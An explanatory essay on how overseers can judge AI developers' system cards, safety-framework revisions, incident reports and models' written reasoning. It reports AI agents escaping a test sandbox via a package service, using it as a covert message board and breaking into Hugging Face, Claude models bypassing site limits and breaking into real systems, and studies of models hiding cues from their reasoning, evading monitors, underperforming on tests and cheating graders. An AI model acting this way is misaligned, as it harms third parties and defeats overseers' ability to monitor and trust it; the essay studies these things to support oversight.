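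None of the nine gave outsiders a way to verify that they were using the model described in the card. OpenAI's GPT-5 card, for example, gives results for "gpt-5-thinking", while customers can request a version dated 7 August 2025. The card doesn't state whether the two are the same. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases over 19 months. Abraham and Bucknall also cite the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores major developers on a broad set of indicators and in which disclosure after release was one of the weakest areas.

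Readers often can't tell how the developer ran a test either. The *Evaluation Cards* project gathered about 102,000 public results for 5,816 models. Of the model-test combinations, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the maximum answer length or the temperature, which controls how random the answers are. In 180 cases, both the developer and an outsider reported a result for the same model on the same test. The outsiders' records contained 16.6% of these settings on average, and the developers' contained none.

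These figures cover all kinds of public benchmarks, not just the safety tests in system cards, and some of the blanks may come from how the project collected its data. But the settings can affect scores. Where several organisations reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 cases.

A long card can have all of these gaps. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, an online index, puts OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra at 28,000 words. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5 ran to 319 pages, and a regular reader of such cards who reviewed it in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reported skipping parts of it.

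### Do the scores support the conclusion?

A card can report a score accurately and still not explain why the developer considers the model safe. Stein-Perlman (June 2025) argued in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* that this was normal. For example, OpenAI had said its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats. o3 matched or beat human experts on three of OpenAI's four biology tests, and OpenAI said scores on the fourth were nearing the ceiling. These results seemed to suggest that o3 was dangerous, and OpenAI didn't explain why it thought otherwise or what score would have changed its mind.

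One reader replied that high thresholds are defensible because benchmarks leave out much of what makes real work hard, such as keeping track of a long project. That may well be right, but a developer relying on this argument needs to make it in the card, where readers can judge whether it still holds for the next model.

Stein-Perlman also argued that developers were underestimating their models through weak elicitation:

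- On a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic got a score of 0.21 from Claude Sonnet 3.6, while METR had got 0.51 from the same model. Anthropic's score for the newer Sonnet 3.7 was 0.24, so the choice of tester made ten times as much difference as the choice of model. Anthropic had warned that its scores weren't directly comparable with METR's.
- Other researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with better elicitation, and on one set the score rose from 5% to 100%.
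- Google DeepMind first reported about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then recalculated the score to allow several attempts and got about 0.72.

Stein-Perlman describes these examples as cherry-picked, so they show how large the error can be but not how large it usually is. A conclusion can also be right even when the score is wrong. Meta's model didn't have dangerous hacking abilities, although the tests hadn't shown this.

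More recent cards explain more. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) gives a threshold for each of its main biology tests. OpenAI rates a model "High" if it could meaningfully help novices create known threats, and "Critical" if it could help an expert develop a dangerous new threat or do the whole job without human help. In the table, the scores in brackets count every refusal as correct, because a model that refuses may still know the answer.

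| What the test measures | Level | Threshold | Astra's best score | Crossed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solving problems in virology experiments | High | 31% | 55.8% (63.1%) | Yes |
| Correcting published lab procedures | High | 54% | 41.4% (45.4%) | No |
| Knowledge that usually takes hands-on experience | High | 80% | 63.3% (90.0%) | Yes, counting refusals |
| Correcting unpublished lab procedures | High | 36.4% | 48.4% (63.5%) | Yes |
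| Predicting how well altered virus shells package | Critical | 0.60 | 0.53 | No |
| Predicting how mutations affect a human protein | Critical | 0.60 | 0.40 | No |
| Predicting which cells bat coronaviruses can enter | Critical | 0.75 | 0.45 | No |
| Predicting how a bacterial virus evolves (lower is better) | Critical | 9.40 | 12.58 | No |

OpenAI concluded that Astra is High but not Critical. Readers can follow the reasoning for High, since the thresholds come from human experts' scores and Astra passed three of the four. The reasoning for "not Critical" is harder to check. OpenAI calls the Critical thresholds preliminary and bases them largely on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. It doesn't say whether it set them before it saw Astra's scores, or how many Astra would have had to cross to count as Critical.

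OpenAI acknowledges that its tests give only a lower bound on what the model can do, because better prompts or further training might bring out more. The scores can therefore show that the model has crossed a danger threshold, but they cannot rule it out. This matters most for the virus-shell test, where Astra scored 0.53 against a threshold of 0.60.

OpenAI's elicitation avoids some of the faults that Stein-Perlman described. For most of the Critical tests, OpenAI also used a version of Astra trained not to refuse, and it allowed several attempts on some hacking tests. But it describes its methods for finding the model's best performance only in general terms, so outsiders can't estimate how much higher the scores might go. Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI reports that Astra solved 78% of a set of debugging problems from its own AI research. It says this is below its threshold for High but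 doesn't give the threshold in the text.

### One virology test, from o3 to GPT-6 Astra

The first test in the table, the Virology Capabilities Test, shows how hard it can be to follow a single measurement from one system card to the next. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, developed the test, which asks models to work out what has gone wrong in a laboratory experiment.

For the o3 card of April 2025, OpenAI used a version of the virology test in which the model picks one correct answer. Both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%, so o3 appeared to be no better at virology. SecureBio later recommended a harder version, in which the model must select every true statement and no false ones. (With five options, a guess would be right one time in five on the easier version, but only about one time in 31 on the harder one.) When SecureBio gave both models the harder version,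 o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%. Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier version may have been too easy to show a difference between the models. SecureBio's advice came out after the card, so OpenAI had not ignored it, but the card still gave readers the wrong impression.

By September 2026, OpenAI had switched to the harder version. In the Astra card, OpenAI explains that this is SecureBio's preferred format, and takes its threshold of 31% from the scores of 36 virologists. It doesn't mention there that the o3 card used a different format. On the harder version, the score rose from 44% for o3 to 55.8% for Astra, but someone comparing the two cards would see 59% for o3 and 55.8% for Astra, and might conclude that OpenAI's models had become slightly worse at virology.

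Refusals also make the comparison harder. The two figures for Astra, 55.8% and 63.1%, imply that it refused about 7% of the questions. Excluding those questions gives a score of about 60%. SecureBio, which excludes refused questions, got 57.8% from a pre-release version of Astra. The two results are close enough to suggest that weak elicitation by OpenAI wasn't a serious problem on this test.

The Astra card includes three of the four biology tests in the o3 card. It omits the fourth, a set of long-form questions about biological risks, and its biology section gives no reason. Free Systems lists seven other OpenAI cards published between the two, so a reader may have to search all seven to find out when and why the test was dropped.

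OpenAI handled two other tests better. It had decided to replace these older tests for the Critical level, but it reported Astra's scores on them one last time and explained their flaws. In one, the model had to pick out which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target. It wasn't supposed to know that only one would, but some intermediate versions of Astra worked this out from a label in the test software containing "single_true". In the other, OpenAI was scoring DNA designs against another model's predictions instead of laboratory results. Because the card includes the old scores, readers can see that OpenAI wasn't dropping tests whose thresholds Astra had just crossed.

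Anthropic was less clear about a biology benchmark in 2025. Stein-Perlman points out that in its system card for Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic called the benchmark saturated, meaning that scores were too high for it to be useful, and said it could no longer rule out danger. In its card for Claude 4, Anthropic reported that its models were below the benchmark's threshold and didn't mention the earlier judgement.

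A system card can look more reassuring even as models become more capable, because developers replace saturated tests with harder ones. They have good reason to do this, but models that saturate a test of dangerous capabilities are doing alarmingly well on it, and their first scores on a harder test will usually fall below its threshold.

### When is it reasonable to withhold details?

Some omissions protect the public. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's July 2026 guidance, *What information should AI evaluators share?*, recommends openness by default but advises testers to withhold datasets with dangerous contents, as well as insights that would help people get round a model's safeguards. When Astra found previously unknown flaws in a widely used browser and an operating system, OpenAI reported that the attacks had worked but withheld the products' names because some systems might not yet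 be patched, which is a strong reason. OpenAI also left its detailed bioweapon scenarios out of the card but showed them to selected outsiders for comment.

Keeping test questions secret can also keep a test valid. If developers train a model on a test's questions, its score no longer shows how well it would do on new ones. OpenAI suspects that this affected a hacking benchmark on which Astra scored 100%. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then succeeded with a different one that it remembered. Having seen the questions makes a model look more dangerous on a test of dangerous capabilities, but would make it look safer on a test of whether it refuses harmful requests. The Canadian AI Safety Institute therefore recommends that testers keep a large share of their questions private.

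Reed and colleagues suggest that developers may leave out elicitation details because they are commercially valuable. This is plausible because the methods that get the best performance from a model in a test could also improve a competitor's product. But the Canadian guidance doesn't list trade secrets as a reason for withholding information, and an overseer has more reason to be suspicious of this justification, since almost any embarrassing detail could be called commercially sensitive. Reed and colleagues propose that the developer show the full details to an independent party, which would state publicly whether the elicitation followed good practice.

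All of these reasons apply much more to the contents of a test than to basic facts about it. A developer can describe how it built a dangerous dataset without publishing the dataset, and can print one sample question with the pathogen's name removed. Stating the temperature, the number of attempts or the score that would have caused concern reveals very little. Naming the tested version doesn't seem technically difficult either. Abraham and Bucknall note that Replicate, a company that hosts other developers' models, labels each version with a code computed from its contents, which lets customers check that it hasn't changed.

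Developers more likely omit many of these facts out of habit than out of secrecy, since they leave out the sampling temperature whether the results are good or bad.

### What does a candid disclosure prove?

Developers also publish findings that make them look bad. OpenAI reports in the Astra card's opening summary that the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor. Later in the card, OpenAI admits that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra deliberately underperforming on tests, which weakens the evidence from the card's capability tests.

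How much an overseer should learn from such a disclosure depends on who else knew about the problem. Suppose the overseer thinks a developer is equally likely to be open or guarded, where an open developer publishes every bad result and a guarded one publishes only those it expects to come out anyway. If an outside evaluator already has the result, both kinds of developer will publish it, so the overseer learns nothing about which kind this is. If only the developer's staff know, a guarded developer might still publish it one time in five because it overestimates the risk of a leak. Publication would then raise the chance that the developer is open from 50% to 83%. The admission about underperformance is the stronger kind of evidence because it came from OpenAI's own tests.

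Where a developer puts bad news in a system card also matters. UK AISI, a British government body that tests AI models, gave Astra simulated hacking exercises whose instructions didn't mention internet access. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise or took similar malicious actions. OpenAI reports this in the body of the card, but its opening summary says that Astra is better than its predecessor at staying within its authorised scope. Both can be true, but someone who read only the summary would not learn about the attacks.

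The Norwegian research centre Simula also objects, in its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, that Anthropic placed declines in safety quietly beneath a reassuring headline. The card included UK AISI's finding that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. It also reported that the model had become worse at resisting malicious instructions hidden in its input and at handling self-harm risks.

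Developers also show candour, to a lesser degree, when they correct published cards. The day after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic logged several corrections in it. It removed a quotation that had come from another model and corrected its account of an outside evaluator's findings. OpenAI revised Astra's scores on a health benchmark after finding that it had set the test up wrongly. Such corrections show that a developer will fix errors it notices, but these ones did the developers little harm. They also mean that two people may have read different versions of the same card. Within two days of releasing Fable 5, Anthropic had replaced one of the model's safeguards and rewritten the card to match, so an overseer should record the date of the version it relied on.

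A developer can be candid about one subject but not another. Simula judged that Anthropic disclosed more than OpenAI and Google did about contamination, which occurs when a model sees test questions during training. But in the card that reported Mythos 5's declines in safety, Anthropic no longer disclosed certain details about contaminated training data.

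## How complete are safety framework reports and incident disclosures?

AI has no register of safety tests, but a safety framework can partly serve as one. If a developer has promised to run a test on every new model, anyone can see when a result is missing. That should concern overseers more than a missing result from a test the developer may never have run.

This works only if outsiders can tell when a promise is due. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) quotes an earlier Anthropic policy that called for a full assessment after a fourfold increase in "Effective Compute" (roughly, training compute adjusted for better methods). Outsiders can't observe Effective Compute, so they couldn't know when an assessment was overdue. But they can check whether Anthropic's Risk Reports, which are due every three to six months, arrive on time.

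### Promises that change between versions

A developer can also close a gap by revising its commitments. Zhu collected the public versions of twelve developers' safety frameworks and any explanations they published for revising them. Zhu then traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions by seven of the developers.

Zhu counts a change as material if it alters what a commitment covers, what triggers it, who carries it out, how binding it is, what the developer will publish, or what must follow from a result. A material change is "silent" if someone who read only the developer's account of the revision wouldn't learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction. Silent changes aren't necessarily secret, because readers can usually compare the old and new texts.

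Developers gave some account of eight of the revisions, which contained 392 material changes. They properly identified 36% of these changes. For another 34%, they mentioned only the general kind of commitment or left out the direction of the change, and they didn't mention the remaining 30% at all. Zhu's headline figure of 64% counts both the vague mentions and the omissions as silent. The other four revisions were by xAI, which published no account of them.

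Of the 306 changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it out of the framework. Developers did not clearly identify 70% of these changes, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment. If a vague mention counts as disclosure, the undisclosed shares fall to 33% and 30%. Developers therefore mentioned both kinds of change about equally often, but were vaguer about the first kind.

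Some of the removed wording would have helped an overseer. xAI replaced a numerical limit on how often its model could be dishonest in a particular test with a general statement about acceptable risk. Google DeepMind removed the figure "2x" from a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, while announcing that it had "sharpened" its definitions. OpenAI made its promise to keep enabling outside research and government access discretionary, and did not mention this in a twelve-item change log.

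Overseers have to compare a framework with its earlier versions to notice that the developer no longer promises a test. They can then treat the change itself as evidence. Suppose a developer drops a test from its framework 10% of the time if its next model is safe and 30% of the time if it is unsafe. An overseer who thought the model had a 50% chance of being safe should lower that estimate to 25% after seeing the test dropped. If developers drop tests only because the tests have become too easy, the change is not evidence either way.

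A marked-up copy showing every edit makes it easy to compare two versions of a policy. Anthropic published one for the change from version 3.0 of its policy to 3.1, and it showed all five material changes, including two that Anthropic had not identified in its prose summaries. Anthropic has published such copies for five of its seven revisions, but not for the largest, which made 86 material changes.

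Zhu's percentages depend on difficult judgements. Language models helped with the coding and did all the reliability checks, and no other person coded the changes independently. When Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, the share of changes that developers hadn't mentioned at all fell from 53% to 30%, but the headline figure fell only from 67% to 64%. Counting by section of the document instead of by commitment reduces the headline figure to 49%. The study also measures only what developers promised, not whether they kept those promises.

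### Models that never get a system card

One of the two changes that Anthropic's summaries didn't identify concerned which internal models a Risk Report must cover. This matters because developers publish system cards when they release models, but they can use a model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. The model that did most of the damage in the Hugging Face intrusion, described below, was a research prototype that OpenAI didn't intend to release, so OpenAI didn't have to publish a system card for it.

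Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, argue that such models carry risks of their own. A model that writes a developer's code or produces training data could sabotage safety research or corrupt its successors. They want developers to disclose, among other things:

- how the internal models' abilities differ from those of public models
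- how long the models work without human steering
- what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews
- whether staff have tried to get the models to fool their monitors

They acknowledge that some of this could help competitors or push them to speed up their own work. They propose publishing summaries and giving the sensitive details to regulators and auditors. They also suggest reporting benchmark scores at each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. A fixed schedule would make a missing report easy to notice even when the developer had made no public release.

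Without such a schedule, silence about internal models is weak evidence, because outsiders don't know whether there was anything to report. An overseer should treat the latest system card as a description of one model and not assume that model is the most capable one the developer has. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic staff were already using Mythos Preview widely during the later stages of its development.

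### Incidents that nobody counts

Criminologists use the term "dark figure" for crimes that never enter official records. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) applies the term to AI incidents. The public hears of an incident only if someone was monitoring the activity, recognised that something had gone wrong and decided to publish it.

Monitoring is incomplete. Lemieux and Abouzeid report that OpenAI's monitors covered 20% of samples in the training runs behind two of its published cases. That figure applies only to those runs, not to the whole company. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company monitors "many" of its most advanced reinforcement learning runs and "a significant majority" of its internal use of coding agents. But OpenAI wasn't running these monitors on the evaluations that led to the intrusion.

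Developers can also miss incidents in records they already have. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) confirms an example that Lemieux and Abouzeid cite. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and reported on 30 July that Claude models had broken into real systems in three incidents. In August, while preparing material for METR, Anthropic came across a set of transcripts that the search had missed. They contained a fourth incident, from January.

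Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents and no others that were as severe. This is reassuring, but less than it may seem from the number of transcripts, because a scan that caught only 70% of such incidents would still find all four known ones 24% of the time. Anthropic also already knew what those four looked like.

The count also leaves out incidents that were never published. Lemieux and Abouzeid quote OpenAI's own warning that its reports "shouldn't be considered reflective of how often misalignment occurs". They also describe how Transluce, an independent laboratory, used public web records to find activity by such agents in March 2026, when the earliest known activity had been in May. Lemieux and Abouzeid's own collection of 18 incidents has the same limitation, and they don't use it to estimate how common incidents are.

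### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, in which AI agents try to break into software. The agents were not supposed to have access to the internet, but they reached it through Artifactory, a service that supplied them with software packages. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, looking for solutions to the test.

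| Date | What people found | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet | The warning didn't reach the leaders who later handled the incident |
| 27 June | An alert led OpenAI's responders to agents using Artifactory as a message board | On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
| 5 July | OpenAI found that agents had taken control of Artifactory | OpenAI made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July |
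| 16 July | Hugging Face had found an intrusion, but didn't know which model was behind it | Hugging Face told the public |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI investigated an alert and traced the intrusion to its own agents | OpenAI told Hugging Face, and the public on 21 July |

Three days after OpenAI's disclosure, Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported that the company had promised a technical report but given no date. OpenAI published the report on 26 August, the same day METR published its separate investigation.

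Before 16 July, outsiders could infer very little from the absence of bad news. Suppose an overseer had thought there was a 10% chance that a serious incident had occurred at OpenAI, and a 30% chance that, if one had, OpenAI would already have found and disclosed it. Hearing nothing should have lowered the first estimate only to about 7%. The public web records that Transluce later examined held some clues, but an outsider would have had to know where to look.

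In the opinion piece *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, Freedman and Hadfield (2026) write that the public knows about the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents only because the companies chose to disclose them. This claim fits Anthropic's incidents better than OpenAI's. Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion and might have identified the culprit, so even a guarded developer would have had reason to come forward. OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July is therefore weak evidence that the company is generally open.

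The admission about 27 June is better evidence because it was embarrassing and came from OpenAI's own records. However, OpenAI had by then brought in outside investigators who might have found it anyway. The admission appears in the technical report. The shorter account OpenAI published the same day mentions the late May sighting but not the June decision to let the test continue.

OpenAI also reports that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. However, OpenAI had already used what it learned from the investigation to make its monitor better at catching this kind of behaviour. Detecting this incident is therefore weaker evidence that the monitor works than detecting a new one would be.

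### Anthropic's October report

The cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, were much milder. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade its web tool's limits. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) describes one case in which Claude Haiku 4.5 told a local police department that it might have information about a homicide.

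Anthropic found these cases in its own testing and internal use. It notified the agencies and briefed the White House. It also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). It didn't name the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. That is a good reason, but leaving out the names makes the account harder for outsiders to check.

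Readers should have suspected that there were milder cases as early as September, when Anthropic wrote that its scan had found no other cases "of similar or worse severity" than the four break-ins. Like Grossman's label of "at least six" apples, this was true but vague. If Anthropic had found nothing else at all, it would have had every reason to say so.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* gave a similar hint on 31 August. It reported that models had exploited flaws in the set-up of the company's test environments, but that none of these flaws had led to a compromise of outside systems. A reader could not have learned from either statement how many milder cases there were, or that they involved government websites. Even the October report describes "examples", and its claim of minimal harm covers only the cases Anthropic had "identified to date".

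### Why a rising count can be good news

Anthropic presented the October report as part of an effort to publish more often about how its models behave. Such an effort raises the number of known incidents even if the models haven't changed. So does better monitoring, as in this invented example:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that happen | 100 | 60 |
| Share in monitored activity | 20% | 90% |
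| Share of those that staff recognise | 50% | 80% |
| Share of those that the developer publishes | 50% | 80% |
| Published incidents | 5 | 35 |

The number of published incidents rises sevenfold while the true number falls by 40%. An overseer who knew the three percentages could estimate the true number from the published one, much as researchers correct for publication bias. In year 1 an incident had a 5% chance of being published (20% × 50% × 50%), so the overseer would estimate about 100 incidents from the 5 published. In year 2 the chance was 58%, so the estimate from 35 published incidents would be about 60.

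A count of zero published incidents also means little without these percentages. A developer that had ten incidents would publish none 60% of the time if each had a 5% chance of being published, but only about one time in 5,000 if the chance were 58%.

A rising count can still mean rising danger, which can be tested by holding detection constant. OpenAI later applied the same kind of monitoring across a training run that contributed to the model behind the intrusion. It found that agents increasingly probed off-limits systems as training went on. More thorough monitoring in the later stages can't easily explain that increase.

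Overseers can learn more from incident rates than from incident counts, because rates also account for the runs in which nothing went wrong. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in tests where UK AISI deliberately allowed internet access, Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs (21%). Lemieux and Abouzeid's figures for the same tests imply a rate of 1 in 35 runs (3%) for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. UK AISI ran these tests with the developers' cyber safeguards switched off, so the rates don't apply to ordinary use.

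## How much does a model's own explanation reveal?

Developers often learn why a model did something by reading what it wrote at the time. For example, Anthropic's account of how Mythos 5 mistook a real system for a simulation depends on the model's written reasoning, often called its chain of thought.

### Why silence means less from a model

In the disclosure models that produce unraveling, the sender knows the facts, can't make false statements about them, and wants the audience to think well of it. An overseer can't safely assume any of this about a language model. The language model can write something false, and it may have no access to the causes of its own behaviour. Training may also have rewarded certain kinds of explanation whether or not they were true.

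Unraveling therefore can't start, because a model with good news can't prove it. A model can write "I took no shortcuts" whether or not it took one. Dye's model, in which the sender may have nothing to report, doesn't apply either, because it assumes that an uninformed sender can't pretend to be informed. A language model with no record of why it chose an answer can still produce a fluent reason. People do this too. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites 1977 experiments by Nisbett and Wilson in which participants confidently gave reasons for their choices that were demonstrably not the causes.

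*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) shows how little an overseer can infer when a model doesn't report an internal state. The researchers altered a model's internal activity to create what they call a pain state. The state changed the model's behaviour, and they could still detect it at the point where the model formed its answer. They could also train the model to name the state without error. Yet when they asked the model about it without that training, it reported the state no more often than in matched controls, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points. An overseer would have been wrong to conclude from the missing reports that the state was absent. Treating them as a sign of concealment would have wrongly implicated the controls, where they were just as common.

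### Planting a cue and reading the explanation

A model's explanation is faithful if it includes what caused the answer. To test this, researchers change something in the input, see whether the answer changes, and check whether the explanation mentions the change. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, published by OpenAI in December 2025) gives the example of a multiple-choice question with an added statement that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D. If the model switches to D when the statement is added but cites only scientific reasons, its explanation is unfaithful.

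Researchers also need to run the question without the hint, because the model might have picked D anyway. Suppose it picks D 25% of the time without the hint and 85% of the time with it. The hint must then account for at least 60 of every 85 D answers, or 71%, although nobody can tell which ones. Guan and colleagues therefore check whether a reader of the explanations flags at least that share of the D answers, and how often the same reader wrongly flags answers given without any hint.

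Turpin and colleagues used this method in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They found that cues in the prompt shifted the models' answers, which the models generally rationalised without mentioning the cue. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tried the method on reasoning models, which are trained to reason at length before answering. According to the summary in *Agentic Large Language Models*, these models used planted hints but usually did not acknowledge this in their written reasoning.

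Newer models still follow hints without mentioning them. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, tested eleven models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For each model they chose 60 difficult science questions that it could usually answer correctly, then planted a wrong answer in what looked like data attached to the question. All eleven models followed the hint more often than chance would explain, and often did not mention it. GPT-5.5 gave the planted answer without mentioning the hint 38 percentage points more often than it picked the same answer when there was no hint. For gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from the same company, the difference was 3 points.

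A model that often follows hints doesn't necessarily hide them often. Gemini 3 Flash was the easiest to sway, but when it followed a hint, it mentioned the hint about as often as the average model. GPT-5.5 was only moderately easy to sway but was the most likely to leave the hint out of its explanation.

How often a model's reasoning discloses the influence of a cue also depends on where the cue comes from. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open-weight models questions on contested matters, such as a county vote on resettling refugees, along with clues to the user's own views. Among answers that matched those views, they measured how often the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer. All 15 models recorded it less often when the clue arrived through a tool, such as an email search, than when the same text was in the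 user's message. They also recorded it less often when they had to infer the user's views than when the text stated them. The gap between tool and message was 8 points for one model and 77 for another. Telling models that someone would monitor their reasoning had different effects on different models and didn't reliably close the gap.

This test is looser than the planted-answer test. Gema and colleagues counted a case only if the model had been noncommittal without the clue, but some answers could still have matched the user's views by chance. The exact rates depended on which AI judge read the reasoning, although both judges found the same gaps. The concern for an overseer is that AI agents get much of their information through tools, while the best-known faithfulness tests put the cue in the user's message.

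### What an admission and a silence are worth

Suppose that a model takes an improper shortcut in 10% of its tasks. Its explanation admits a shortcut in 40% of the cases where it used one and in 2% of the cases where it didn't. In 1,000 tasks, the overseer would see:

| | Explanation admits a shortcut | Explanation doesn't | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model used a shortcut | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Model didn't use one | 18 | 882 | 900 |
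| Total | 58 | 942 | 1,000 |

An admission raises the chance that the model used a shortcut from 10% to 69% (40 of 58 admissions), while silence lowers it only to 6.4% (60 of 942 silent cases). A model that used the shortcut is 20 times as likely to admit to it as a model that didn't, but a model that didn't is only 1.6 times as likely to be silent. The overseer should therefore act on an admission but treat silence as weak evidence that the model behaved properly.

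The strength of an admission depends mostly on the 2% rate of false admissions. If the model instead admitted a shortcut in 10% of the cases where it took none, for example because training had made it admit shortcuts too readily, the chance that an admission was true would be only 31%.

These rates also matter when an overseer compares two versions of a model. Suppose admissions fall from 58 per 1,000 tasks to 30. If the model is as candid as before, it now takes shortcuts in only 2.6% of tasks. But admissions would fall just as far if the model took as many shortcuts as before and admitted 12% of them instead of 40%. The overseer can't distinguish these cases using the explanations alone, and needs tests in which other evidence shows that the model took the shortcut.

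### Reasoning that a model has to write down

There is a good case for reading a model's reasoning even though it is incomplete. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) points out that a model has no direct incentive to make its reasoning look innocent when training rewards only the final result. Models caught misbehaving have written things like "Let's hack" and "Let's sabotage".

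Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why a model might reveal its plans in this way. It may tend to think in writing, or it may have to, because today's models can do only a limited amount of computation before they write something down. The second reason is more reliable, because a model can't skip a step it needs to reach the answer, whereas the next round of training could remove a tendency.

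Dhoot and colleagues tested this by replacing the planted answer with a small calculation that led to it. Silent use of the hint then fell close to chance for most models, and for GPT-5.5 it fell from 38 points above chance to 5. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many of these hints but almost always showed the calculation. The experiment doesn't show whether the other models were unable to work out the hint silently or were less willing to use it once they had to spell it out. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) also found exceptions in two small models, cases where written reasoning determined whether the model gave the hinted answer but a monitor reading that reasoning still missed the hint's influence.

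Guan and colleagues measured how well a monitor, itself an AI model, could detect misbehaviour and other properties across a large set of tests. Their score multiplies the share of real cases the monitor catches by the share of innocent cases it correctly passes. Random guessing scores 0.25, and flagging everything scores 0. The explanations in the shortcut example would score 0.40 × 0.98, or 0.39. Monitors that read only the reasoning did much better than monitors that saw only actions and answers, and longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. Guan and colleagues called most models "fairly, but not perfectly, monitorable". They found clear misses in tasks that were impossible because a tool or information was missing. The model needed only to claim that it had done the work in those tasks, which takes hardly any reasoning.

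GPT-6 Astra has since weakened the case for relying on written reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its reasoning. Better behaviour can't fully explain this, because monitorability tests measure how often the monitor catches misbehaviour that did occur, much like the 40% in the shortcut example. Shorter reasoning can't fully explain it either, because The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card as finding lower scores at most output lengths.

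Astra is also better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. On OpenAI's measure of this, Astra scored 60.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 16.1%, according to the news site Forkast. OpenAI's earlier post *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* treated low control as a safety advantage. OpenAI stresses that Astra evaded monitors largely in tests where it was instructed to, and that it breaks safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. Both points are fair, but the evidence that Astra behaves well partly depends on monitors that now catch less.

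Training can unintentionally make a model less candid. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for shorter reasoning, which is cheaper to run, and the reasoning became less complete and harder to follow. They also deliberately trained a small model to cheat on coding tests without alerting a monitor, until the monitor caught only 1.4% of the cheating. They then rewarded the model for reasoning that made its output easier to predict, without telling it what the monitor looked for. The monitor's catch rate rose to 37%, while false alarms rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. This is encouraging, but the monitor still missed most of the cheating.

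An overseer could also examine a model's internal activity instead of its explanation. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) cites a finding by Mirtaheri and Belkin that simple classifiers, applied to this activity before the model had written any reasoning, predicted its use of a hint just as well as a monitor that read all the reasoning.

### Rewarding a model for reporting its faults

*How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes OpenAI's attempt to give models a reason to be honest. A model first answers a request, then responds to a separate prompt by listing the instructions it should have followed and saying whether it followed them. Training rewards this "confession" only for honesty, and an admission doesn't reduce the reward for the original answer. Regulators rarely give developers similar protection when they admit a problem.

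Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that honesty is then the easiest way to earn the reward. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a coding problem and a 50% chance of fooling the judge with a fake solution, so faking earns more reward on average. When the model has to confess, it might also fool the judge half the time by denying the fake. But admitting the fake earns more than denying it if the judge accepts a true admission more than half the time, and an admission is easy to check because the judge knows where to look. The argument depends on admissions being easy to check, so it is weaker for misconduct that a judge couldn't confirm even after being told.

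Early results support it. In one experiment, the judge was bad at counting words, and the model learned to fool it by labelling its sentences with false word counts. The same judge graded the model's confessions, yet these became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly all of its failures. Training had little effect on confessions about good behaviour, so it doesn't seem to have produced many false admissions.

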